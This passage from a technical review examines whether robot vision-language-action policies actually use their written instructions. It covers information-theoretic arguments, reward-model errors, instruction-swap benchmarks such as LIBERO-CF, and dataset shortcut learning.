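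A policy may also be able to satisfy several goals in turn, as an agent in Playhouse could by walking from object to object. A policy that ignores its instruction would score 75% if it had time to try three of the four objects in the room. The second premise is therefore better stated as the claim that no single way of behaving over a whole episode does well on all the goals. A short time limit and ending the episode in failure after the first wrong choice both help make this true.

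Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, derive a lower limit that takes the actions into account. They train robots to navigate from written instructions, and describe each short stretch of movement with a simple command $\ell^a$, such as "turn left" or "go forward". They compute this command from the movement itself, so it can't carry more information about the instruction than the movement does. That gives

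$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\ \ge\ H(\ell^a\mid v)-H(\ell^a\mid \ell,v).$$

The first term is high when the robot makes many different movements from the same viewpoint, and the second is low when the instruction determines the movement. If half of the instructions at a junction lead left, half lead right and none is ambiguous, the mutual information is at least 1 bit, but if sixteen paraphrases all lead left, the lower bound is zero. Glossop and colleagues use this reasoning to justify adding new instructions, with matching movements, to existing recordings.

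### Scorers that pay for the wrong task

So far the reward has been perfect. A text-based reward makes mistakes, and these can reduce what a policy gains by reading. Suppose some cue in the scene suggests a task, and the suggestion is right with probability $q$. The scorer pays $t$ on average when the policy does the instructed task and $f$ when it does a different one. A policy that follows its instruction earns $t$. A policy that is just as skilful but follows the cue earns $qt+(1-q)f$. The instruction-follower's advantage is therefore

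$$t-\big[qt+(1-q)f\big]=(1-q)(t-f).$$

The first factor is the share of episodes in which the cue is wrong, and the second is how much the scorer cares.

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, the follower earns 0.90. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the policy that relies on it earns 0.87, so reading the instruction gives an advantage of 0.03. If four tasks are equally likely, so that $q=0.25$, the policy that relies on the cue earns 0.45, and the advantage of reading is also 0.45, fifteen times as large with the same scorer.

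Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured real values of $t$ and $f$. They asked a simulated robot to open a cabinet's middle drawer and recorded how reward models scored attempts that opened the upper drawer instead. Robometer, which its developers had trained partly to penalize doing the wrong task well, gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. RoboReward gave both 0.95. On a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy of nearly the same colour, Robometer scored the wrong cube higher in one of the arrangements.

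Luo and colleagues also found a way to fix the reward in simulation. Before scoring an attempt, they redraw the images with every object the instruction doesn't name returned to its original position, so opening the wrong drawer looks the same as doing nothing. The table shows the formula applied to their average scores.

| Task and reward | Right task ($t$) | Wrong object ($f$) | Advantage at $q=0.25$ | Advantage at $q=0.95$ |
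|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer, Robometer on redrawn images | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.55 | 0.67 | −0.09 | −0.006 |
| Stacking, Robometer on redrawn images | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

These calculations are only illustrative, because each pair of scores comes from a single instruction and one starting policy's attempts. But they show that setting several tasks in the same room achieves very little if the reward model can't tell them apart. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. On those scores, a policy trained on both instructions would do best by always opening the middle drawer, so it would learn to ignore the instruction.

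Wrong actions can become more common even when the scorer does prefer the right ones. Luo and colleagues analyse training that includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the initial policy. When the penalty is strong, so that the policy has moved only slightly, the frequency $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r].$$

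An outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts.

Suppose $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, and a policy early in training does the right task in 10% of episodes, a wrong one in 30%, and nothing useful in the rest, for which it earns zero. Its average reward is $0.09+0.09=0.18$. A wrong task earns 0.3, which is above that average, so training initially makes wrong tasks more common. Training starts to discourage them only once the average rises above 0.3.

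This is close to what happened with the drawers. Robometer gave the initial policy an average of 0.32 and its wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, well above that average. Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer attempts. On a real robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the true outcome.

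Each policy in these experiments did one task and had no instruction to read, so the results are about the reward and don't directly measure instruction-following. Still, they mean that a rising success rate is weak evidence for the third premise.

### Whether training finds the better-paid policy

Even if a policy would earn more reward by reading its instruction, training may not produce one that does. An advantage of 0.03 may be too small to affect the result, just as training can stop before it rules out a proxy goal when too few levels distinguish that goal from the intended one.

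A larger advantage doesn't help if the policy never discovers it. Suppose a policy starts out always fetching the mug, in a room where it is equally likely to receive any of four instructions. It earns a reward only when the instruction is to fetch the mug, which is a quarter of the time. Fetching the banana when told to would also earn a reward, but the policy never does this, so reinforcement learning can't strengthen the behavior. The policy needs enough randomness in its actions, or enough behavior left over from earlier training, to sometimes fetch the banana when told to.

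The fourth premise is also ambiguous, because imitation learning doesn't use rewards. It minimizes the policy's error in predicting actions, and a policy can have a low error while doing the wrong task most of the time.

Suppose the four objects are in one room and each demonstration consists of 100 actions. The demonstrator's actions can reveal at most 2 bits about which instruction it was following. The first few movements reveal nearly all of this, since the arm is then visibly heading for one of the objects. If an instruction-blind policy can see from each image what has happened so far, it can predict the later actions as well as a policy that reads the instruction. The best such policy therefore has an extra loss of at most 2 bits per episode, or 0.02 bits per action. But when it controls the robot, it makes the first few movements without knowing the goal, and it fetches the right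 object only a quarter of the time.

Reinforcement learning scores the outcome. With a perfect scorer, $t=1$ and $f=0$, a policy that ignores the instruction gets a reward of 0.25 and one that reads it gets 1. Ignoring the text therefore loses 75% of the reward, and predicting later movements well cannot reduce that loss. Reinforcement learning also lets the policy make its own mistakes and gives them no reward, whereas a set of successful demonstrations contains no episode in which the robot fetches the wrong object. This is the best reason to think that reinforcement learning on many written goals could succeed where imitation of many written goals has not.

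Yardımcı proposes to take this further by changing the instruction partway through an episode. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+0.5\,r_{\text{obey}},$$

where $r_{\text{obey}}$ pays for fulfilling whichever instruction is current, and $r_{\text{task}}$ pays if the last instruction has been fulfilled at the end. After a switch to another task, completing the old one earns nothing. The arm's position then no longer reveals what the policy should be doing, so the first premise can hold throughout the episode. That this will make policies follow more of the switches is still a hypothesis, and Yardımcı allows for the possibility that reward alone won't be enough.

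Reinforcement learning loses its advantage if each scene still determines the task. In a room with only a mug, the policy never does the wrong task, so it never goes unrewarded for doing one. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the VLA OpenVLA to put an object on a plate, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. There were 16 objects, but only one appeared in each training episode, so the policy didn't need the instruction to know what to pick up. Afterwards they put two of the familiar objects on the table and named one.

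| | Grasped the right object, one on the table | Grasped the right object, two on the table | Full success, two on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 92% | 80% | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning | 97% | 82% | 75% |

Reinforcement learning produced a better robot than imitation did, but adding a second object reduced grasping accuracy by similar amounts for both, 15 points for reinforcement learning and 12.5 for imitation. With unfamiliar objects, the reductions were 12.5 and 16 points respectively. These results show no consistent sign that reinforcement learning made the policy rely more on the object's name. Most of its lead in full success seems to come from better handling, since it also led when there was only one object.

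Both policies grasped the named object about 80% of the time, whereas a policy choosing at random would have been right on its first attempt about half the time. Neither training method had required them to read the name. As with $\pi_0$, some of this ability probably came from pretraining.

A lenient scorer weakens reinforcement learning in a different way. A policy that ignores the text loses 75% of the reward only because $f$ is zero. With Robometer's scores for the drawers, reading the text would raise the reward by only about 0.02, even though four tasks share the room and the policy is learning from its own mistakes. Imitation doesn't have this weakness, because a demonstrator who opens the right drawer provides the correct action whether or not any model could have judged the result.

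### Depending on the words without understanding them

If all four premises hold, the policy's actions depend on its instruction. The argument can't establish that the policy understands the words in that instruction, because it works equally well for arbitrary codes. Suppose the designer replaced the four sentences in the room with the numbers 1 to 4, one for each object. The scene still wouldn't reveal the goal, the goals would still need different actions, and the reward could still distinguish between them. The policy would therefore have to learn what each number meant.

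The mutual information can't establish this either. It is 2 bits both for a policy that fetches the named object and for one that fetches the plate when told to fetch the mug and vice versa. The reward in the training room rules out the second policy, but not one that goes to a memorized place for each word, like the agent for which "coin" meant *right*.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that changing the instruction affected robot policies' performance and the actions they predicted in their intermediate layers, but the text only weakly influenced the final action. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, draw on several benchmark studies to argue that most VLAs use instructions as labels for tasks they have already learned and make little use of what the words describe. Such a policy can follow every instruction it trained on and still fail when a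 familiar verb is paired with a new object.

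## How often language-conditioned agents ignore their instructions

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed at more than 90% of the tasks on a standard benchmark, but this is weak evidence that they use their instructions, because they may be able to infer the task from the scene alone. Researchers have three main ways to check whether a model uses its instructions.

One check is to train a policy without text. If it does about as well as a policy trained with text, the tasks didn't require reading. The policy trained with text may still have learned to read, so this check can't establish whether that policy ignores its instructions.

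Researchers can test whether a trained policy uses its instruction by blanking out the text or replacing it with nonsense. If the policy behaves the same way, it doesn't need the text in that scene. A drop in its score is harder to interpret, since the strange input alone may have disrupted the policy.

Researchers can also replace the instruction with a different one that the robot could carry out in the same scene. This is the most informative test, as long as they record what the robot does. If it completes the task it learned in that scene, it has ignored the new instruction. If it does neither task, it may have misread the instruction or lacked the skill.

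### Training with the instructions hidden

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images and demonstrated actions, without instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. The instructions therefore added about three percentage points. The training scenes varied a lot in appearance but offered few different tasks, and the test scenes closely resembled them.

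The researchers then trained on all four LIBERO suites, each with ten tasks. In Spatial, the robot picks out a bowl by its position. In Object, it puts a grocery item in a basket, and in Long, it carries out tasks with several steps. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instructions | 97.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 97.4% |
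| Without instructions | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |

In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene has one task. On Object, the model without instructions did slightly better than the one with them.

The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so a policy without text can score only about 10%. The model that scored 97.4% there must therefore have used its instructions.

The model without text hardly needed language in three suites but could do almost nothing without it in the fourth. Its average of 71% over all four suites is misleading because it looks like a moderate need for language everywhere.

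Text seems to matter more when models are trained on large collections of real robot recordings. On two of these, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, the model without text reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with text. That is about 60% higher, though Lian and colleagues call the losses comparable and take them as a sign of visual shortcuts. They also tested the model without text in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different from the recordings. It almost never succeeded there, while a model with the same architecture succeeded 55.2% of the time when it had instructions. This result confirms that the visual cues that predicted actions in the recordings are fragile, but it also suggests that the model trained with text had learned more than those cues.

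### Blanking or scrambling the text

A policy trained with text instructions may still behave as if it had none. Fang and colleagues tested three VLAs on LIBERO, first with their normal instructions and then without any. One was OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more precise successor to OpenVLA.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | normal | 97.6% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
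| | none | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | normal | 96.8% | 98.8% | 85.2% | 95.8% |
| | none | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | normal | 98.8% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| | none | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs its instructions outside the Goal suite. Without text, its scores are close to those of Lian and colleagues' model, which never received any. $\pi_0$ does far worse without text in every suite, and $\pi_{0.5}$ falls in between. On Goal, all three drop to about 10% or less without text.

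The size of the drop depends on what replaces the instruction, even when the replacement contains no useful information, so these results don't show that $\pi_0$ follows instructions most closely of the three. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that with a generic command such as "do something", $\pi_0$ scored 43.4% on Object and 30.2% on Long, well above its scores with no text. A generic command doesn't identify the task any better than a blank does, so part of the drop with blank text is probably a reaction to unfamiliar input.

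Jiang and colleagues replaced each instruction with an unrelated sentence. $\pi_{0.5}$ then scored 66.4% on Spatial, 64.9% on Object and 78.6% on Long, but only 11.7% on Goal. They also tried keeping the original sentence and replacing only its object names with random nouns. This barely affected $\pi_{0.5}$ on Spatial, Object or Long. More surprisingly, it still scored 81.5% on Goal, where only the text specifies the task. The remaining words, such as "open" or "on top of", may be enough to identify many of the ten familiar sentences. If so, even the near-perfect scores on Goal require much less understanding than they appear to.

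Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, make the stronger claim that these models' output stays the same even when the instruction is corrupted. In the example they show, the robot made nearly the same movements after they replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "xxx". But Jiang and colleagues' random sentences cut the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same suite by a third. Nonsense instructions often leave the robot's choice of task unchanged but make it worse at doing the task.

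Researchers also disagree about where blank instructions reduce performance most. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on Long, and suggest that longer tasks require more guidance from the text. Fang and colleagues found a drop of under ten points on Long and a collapse on Goal. The result from Fang and colleagues is easier to believe, because a policy cannot distinguish the ten Goal tasks without text, and because the result is consistent with the random-sentence results.

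Smaller and older models show the same tendency. In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) tested four models on a benchmark whose instructions mix words with pictures, as in "Put the [picture of a letter] on the [picture of a box]". They replaced the words with random characters but kept the pictures, so the instructions still identified the objects. On the easiest level, the most successful model's success rate fell from 82.7% to 50.8%, still well above chance.

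Parekh and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the words and hiding the pictures, so that an instruction amounted to "put the … on the …" with nothing to identify either object. On the easiest level, two of the models did no worse than before (64.8% compared with 63.9% before, and 67.1% both times). The other two models' success rates fell by about 20 percentage points, to around 60%. All four must have been inferring much of the task from the scene.

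### Rewording the instruction

Many robustness tests rephrase the instruction without changing the task. Fei and colleagues had a language model reword LIBERO's instructions, sometimes drastically. One version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" describes the plate as a flat surface used for holding food. Across ten models, rewording lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. Moving the camera or changing the robot's starting position lowered most models' success much more.

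Scores on this test have improved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the reworded instructions, the highest among the models it compares. The score may reflect a better grasp of paraphrases, but it can't rule out that the model ignores its instructions, because a policy that ignored language altogether would lose nothing when the wording changed. Fei and colleagues saw the same problem when OpenVLA-OFT held up fairly well against rewording, so they ran the blank-instruction test to find out whether it understood language or didn't use it.

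### Naming a different task in the same scene

To measure neglect directly, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot new instructions that it could carry out in them. It has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) names objects that had only been part of the background.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) names a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has longer tasks with new targets.
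- CF-OOD (15 tasks) names objects that were absent from fine-tuning.

The "grounding rate" is the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, even if the robot then drops it or puts it in the wrong place. The success rate counts only completed tasks. Fang and colleagues also calculated both rates for the old task, which the policy had learned in that scene. The two grounding rates can add up to more than 100%, because the robot can touch both objects in one attempt.

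| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Touched the old object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

When OpenVLA-OFT received a new instruction, it usually completed the old task. Even $\pi_{0.5}$, the best of the three models, completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one.

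How often $\pi_0$ ignored its instructions also varied between scenes. In CF-Spatial, it usually touched the named object. In CF-Object, it touched the named object in only 6.0% of attempts and the old object in 59.4%. Yet removing the text on the original Object suite cut its success rate from 98.8% to 26.8%. In those scenes, $\pi_0$ therefore needs a normal instruction to work properly, even though the object named in it has little effect on which one it picks up.

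Lack of skill might explain some of the failures in LIBERO-CF, especially with unfamiliar objects. Jiang and colleagues largely ruled out this explanation in a similar test, which used LIBERO-Object scenes with six objects each. They kept the action and the destination the same and changed only the object to pick up. Every object was visible, within reach, and in the training data. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the camera images will change.

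| Policy | Went for the named object | Went for the old object |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

These figures count committed approaches as well as grasps, so they measure which object the robot chose, whether or not it managed to pick it up. The result for $\pi_{0.5}$ is close to the 11.4% grounding rate that Fang and colleagues found in CF-Object. Fei and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in 2025, when they told robots to pick up the tomato sauce in scenes where the usual target was the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep picking up the soup. Zhou and colleagues also report that the performance of models that score above 90% on the original benchmark nearly collapsed when they changed the task.

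A single policy can rely on its instructions in one scene and mostly ignore them in another. The official LIBERO version of $\pi_{0.5}$ uses one set of weights for all four suites. It scores 98.0% on Goal with text and 10.2% without, so it clearly uses its instructions there, but in CF-Object it usually goes for the old object. This is roughly what one would expect if a policy learns to use instructions only where the scene doesn't determine the task. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the policy trained on the Goal instructions in that scene, whereas the CF-Object instructions are new to their scenes. Giving the policy new instructions in the Goal scene would show whether it had learned to follow language there or had memorized ten sentences.

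### Taking the familiar object away

If the usual target attracts the robot, removing it should help the robot follow instructions. Fang and colleagues removed that target from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions as before.

| Policy | Touched the named object, usual target present | Touched the named object, usual target removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| $\pi_0$ | 70.9% | 92.7% |
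| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 39.3% | 68.5% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% |

Average success doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies could therefore find and handle many of the named objects when the familiar one wasn't there. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, since a robot that reaches for something at random is more likely to hit the right object when there are fewer to choose from. Even without the familiar object, the robots failed to touch the named object in more than a third of attempts, so attraction to the familiar object explains only some of the failures.

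A map of where $\pi_{0.5}$ closed its gripper over 50 trials shows its tendency to grasp the familiar object. With the familiar instruction, the grasps cluster tightly around that object. With no instruction, most are still there. A new instruction shifts some grasps to the object it names, but many remain around the familiar one.

### Real robots

The same thing happens outside simulation. Jiang and colleagues set up six real scenes and gave instructions that named an object other than the usual one. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the task with the usual object in 74.2% of trials and with the named object in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

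Fang and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on their own robot arm with deliberately unbalanced data. Most scenes had 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. In one scene with three identical white cups, the task with the most demonstrations was to pick up the middle cup. The robot touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when told to take the left one, and in only 30% when told to take the right one.

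The robot did better with some objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. It succeeded with a cube in 50% of trials and with a basketball in 60%, although the familiar target, a cup, was also in the scene. In four of the five failures with the cube, it followed its old habit instead. With only ten trials per instruction, the exact percentages mean little, but they show that a policy can retain some ability to follow language even after narrow fine-tuning. The robot may have found the cups harder because they differed only in position, while it could tell the cube and the basketball apart by appearance.

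### Earlier evidence from navigation

Researchers found similar problems in vision-and-language navigation, where an agent follows written directions through a photorealistic simulation of a building. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) examined how well models do at visual navigation and question answering when they get only one kind of input. Lian and colleagues did a version of this check for robots by training without text.

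According to *NavBind* (2026), Hu and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained on R2R, a widely used set of directions, could rely heavily on the structure of the graph of positions they moved between. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2023 navigation study in which nonsensical instructions improved performance. They also cite work showing that agents trained on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, were insensitive to their instructions.

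Navigation is more complicated because an agent can reach the right destination without following the route described. *NavBind* tests for this with pairs of instructions that diverge at a fork in the route. In both cases, the agent reaches the fork with the same history and has completed the same opening directions, but the next direction sends it down a different branch. This swap test for routes provides the correct path for each instruction, so a wrong turn is easy to identify.

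### What reinforcement learning changes

Nearly all of the robots in these tests learned by imitation. In principle, reinforcement learning should penalize ignoring instructions more than imitation learning does when a scene has several possible tasks, but there is very little direct evidence on whether it does.

The navigation results show that the choice of reward matters. *BabyWalk* (2020) compares an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reach the destination with one trained to follow the described route, and the second did better. The paper also cites a finding by Jain and colleagues (2019) that R2R can't reveal this difference, while a version with longer routes can. Reinforcement learning doesn't penalize an agent for ignoring the directions if it can take another route to the destination and still get the full reward.

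Liu and colleagues have made the most detailed comparison for robot arms so far. Adding a second object to the table hurt the imitation policy and the reinforcement-learning policy about equally, and tests with different destinations showed the same pattern. In training, the robot always had to put the object on the same yellow plate, so neither policy needed the instruction to determine the destination. One test replaced the plate with an unfamiliar receptacle. Another put two unfamiliar receptacles on the table and named one in the instruction.

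| Training | Success, one unfamiliar receptacle | Success, two unfamiliar receptacles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 61.5% | 45.8% | 15.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.0% | 59.9% | 15.1 points |

The policy trained by reinforcement learning performed better in both tests, but having to choose between two destinations lowered its performance by almost exactly as much as it lowered the other policy's. The results show no sign that reinforcement learning taught it to pay more attention to the named destination, and there was little reason to expect this, because training never included a choice of destinations.

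Unfamiliar phrasings lowered the reinforcement learning policy's success rate from 93.8% to 89.1% and the imitation policy's from 78.1% to 67.2%. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce substantially stronger semantic generalization, and it did for unfamiliar objects and phrasings. But the rewording test had only one object and one plate, so a policy that ignored its instructions would have done just as well when they were reworded. The reinforcement learning policy's smaller drop could mean that it understood the new phrasings better or that it relied less on the text.

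Liu and colleagues compared two separately trained policies, not one policy before and after reinforcement learning. The results in *LIBERO-Plus* come closer to a before-and-after comparison. One of the models Fei and colleagues tested, RIPT-VLA, is OpenVLA-OFT with a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewards only task completion.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
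| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 80.1% |

Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to either score. This is weak evidence about neglect, again because rewording instructions can't be used to detect it. It is also a poor test of the proposed remedy, because the starting policy already did nearly everything right on LIBERO, and in most of LIBERO's scenes a policy can earn the full reward by doing the usual task without reading the instruction. RIPT-VLA's training method also discards any starting situation in which the policy's attempts all succeed or all fail, since identical rewards give no basis for preferring one attempt over another. The policy therefore learns nothing from scenes where it always succeeds by habit.

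Luo and colleagues measured wrong choices before and after reinforcement learning in their drawer experiments, but each of their policies had only one instruction. Nobody seems to have published a swap test on the same policy before and after reinforcement learning, in scenes where training had rewarded several different tasks. The test would also need a second copy of the policy, given the same amount of reinforcement learning in scenes with one task each, to show whether an improvement came from the rewards or from the mixture of tasks.

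## When adding tasks separates the instruction from the scene

Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings, covers many written tasks but hardly separates them from their scenes. Research groups recorded its datasets independently, with their own robots, rooms and camera positions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) counted 182,158 tasks across 27 of these datasets. Only 165 tasks appeared in more than one dataset, so a policy that recognizes a dataset from its background can rule out nearly all the tasks in the others.

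Three policies trained on the collection behaved as if they had learned a scene shortcut, which means doing the task that the scene suggests, whatever the instruction says. When researchers told the policies, in simulation, to put a spoon on a towel, the policies consistently picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different dataset from the spoon task. More datasets of the same kind would add tasks without discouraging the shortcut. Training can discourage it only with crossed episodes, which pair an instruction with a cue that usually accompanies a different instruction.

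### How much a camera position gives away

Xing and colleagues use a simple model to show how the structure of a dataset creates such cues. Half of the training episodes come from one subset and half from another. The two subsets have no tasks and no camera positions in common, but within each subset the camera position is independent of the task. Write $\ell$ for the task, $v$ for the camera position, and $C$ for the variety inside the subsets, which is the sum of four entropies:

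$$C=H(\ell_1)+H(\ell_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

The overall entropy of the tasks is the average of the two subsets' entropies, plus 1 bit for the choice of subset. The same holds for the camera positions, so $H(\ell)+H(v)=C/2+2$. The camera position reveals which subset an episode belongs to and nothing else about the task, so the mutual information $I(\ell;v)$ is exactly 1 bit. The researchers measure the strength of the link by dividing this by the average of the two entropies:

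$$\bar I(\ell;v)=\frac{2\,I(\ell;v)}{H(\ell)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

If each subset has one task and one camera position, $C=0$ and the normalized information is 1. If each subset has four equally likely tasks and four equally likely camera positions, every entropy is 2 bits, $C=8$, and the normalized information falls to one third.

The camera position gives 1 bit of information about the task in both cases. With eight tasks, that bit rules out four and leaves four, so a policy that ignores its instruction can succeed at most 25% of the time, compared with 100% before.

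Even that improvement depends on whether the variety is in the tasks or in the camera positions. Suppose each subset has a single task, filmed from 16 camera positions. Then $C$ is again 8 and the normalized information is again one third, but every camera position still determines the task, so a policy can score 100% without reading the instruction. Extra camera positions lower the normalized figure by making $H(v)$ larger, but they don't make the instruction more useful. Removing the cue altogether requires the subsets to overlap.

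Xing and colleagues also give a bound for overlapping subsets. Let $K$ be the total probability, in both subsets, of the tasks and camera positions that they share. It runs from 0, when they share nothing, to 4, when they share everything. The bound is

$$\bar I(\ell;v)\le\frac{4-K}{C+4-K},$$

which reaches zero when $K=4$. But the proof works only if each shared task or camera position is equally common in both subsets. Suppose one subset uses the left camera 99% of the time and has the mug as its target 99% of the time, independently, while the other uses the right camera and the plate just as often. Both cameras and both targets occur in both subsets, so $K=4$ and the bound is zero. Yet only about 2% of the episodes are crossed, and the camera still carries 0.86 bits about the target. A few shared examples are therefore not enough to make the cue uninformative, although they may be enough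 to make relying on it costly.

### More viewpoints, and a third object

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues trained policies on tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, in which a simulated arm moves a bowl to a plate from different starting positions. One subset paired some of the bowl's positions with one range of camera angles, and the other paired the remaining positions with another range. The tests swapped the pairings. When each subset had little variety and the two were far apart, the policies failed every test. As the researchers widened the camera ranges, brought them closer together or added bowl positions, the policies mostly relied less on the camera angle and began to succeed. These policies included $\pi_0$, which had already trained on a large amount of robot data.

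Adding camera viewpoints lowered performance when it also tied the viewpoint more closely to the task. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and the success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, dropped to zero on crossed episodes. If the ten tasks were originally split evenly between the two viewpoints, knowing the viewpoint had narrowed the task to five possibilities. With one viewpoint per task, it identified the task exactly, which raised the information it carried about the task from 1 bit to 3.3 bits.

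These simulated tests don't show whether a policy uses its instruction, because the researchers removed the second bowl from LIBERO's scenes. With one bowl left, a policy could succeed in a crossed test just by locating the bowl. This makes the failures more striking, since the policies relied on the camera angle even though the bowl was in view.

A test on a real arm did require the robot to read the instruction. With a tissue bag and a snack bag both on the table, the researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of moving the tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving the snack bag, all from the right. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on these and then gave each instruction with the other camera. A person scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera in the demonstrations, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if the behaviour was unclear.

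| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success on crossed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object had a large effect, though there were only about ten trials per condition. The effect is surprising because the new recordings didn't break either of the original pairings. The tissue bag still never appeared as the target in an image from the right camera. But each camera now came with two possible instructions. If half of each camera's demonstrations used the third object, a policy that relied on the camera alone could be right only half the time. $\pi_0$ had learned to use the instruction to tell the third object from the first two, and it apparently also used the instruction when the cameras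 were swapped.

The artificial images broke the original pairings directly but helped less, possibly because of flaws in the images. In a separate experiment, the researchers digitally swapped the target objects between scenes, which lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

### Writing new instructions for old recordings

Recording crossed episodes by hand is expensive. Glossop and colleagues generate them from existing recordings with a method called CAST. For navigation, it has four steps:

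1. A simple rule divides each recording into stretches such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how sharply the robot turned.
2. At the boundary between two stretches, Gemini 2.5 Pro sees the camera image and writes a different instruction that the robot could have followed from there. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the new instruction might send it left to a door. Gemini also names the simple command that fits.
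3. A separate policy, trained only to follow the simple commands, produces the next eight steps of movement.
4. The new instruction and movement go into the training data with the original image.

The same image now comes with several instructions, each with its own movement. But the data still has no images of what the robot would have seen had it turned the other way, so the policy learns how to start the new task but not how to finish it.

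The researchers added about 86,000 such alternative endings for navigation. They compared the resulting policy with one trained only on instructions that Gemini wrote to describe what the robot actually did. They also applied the method to 60,000 recordings of a robot arm. The table shows the results summed across the individual tasks.

| Test | With alternative instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
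| Go to a named object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Move to a place described relative to something else | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| Robot arm, only the relevant objects present | 35 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Robot arm, other objects present | 32 of 60 | 19 of 60 |

Success in navigation rose from 17% to 50%, a gain of 33 points, though the paper's summary reports 27. The paper also reports a gain of 27 points for the arm when other objects were present, but the results for the individual tasks give a gain of 22. When only the relevant objects were in front of the arm, it could infer the task by looking, and the alternative instructions made little difference. The method therefore seems to have improved the use of language more than the handling of objects.

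One set of results looks very much like a scene shortcut. With other objects on the table, the ordinary policy put the mushroom on the plate in eight of ten trials when told to, but it never put it in the pot or on the cloth. Without the other objects, it had put the mushroom in the pot in eight of ten trials. However, it moved to the correct side of a pillar in all ten trials, five to the left and five to the right, which would be hard for a policy that never used its text. The policy with alternative instructions moved to the correct side in only two.

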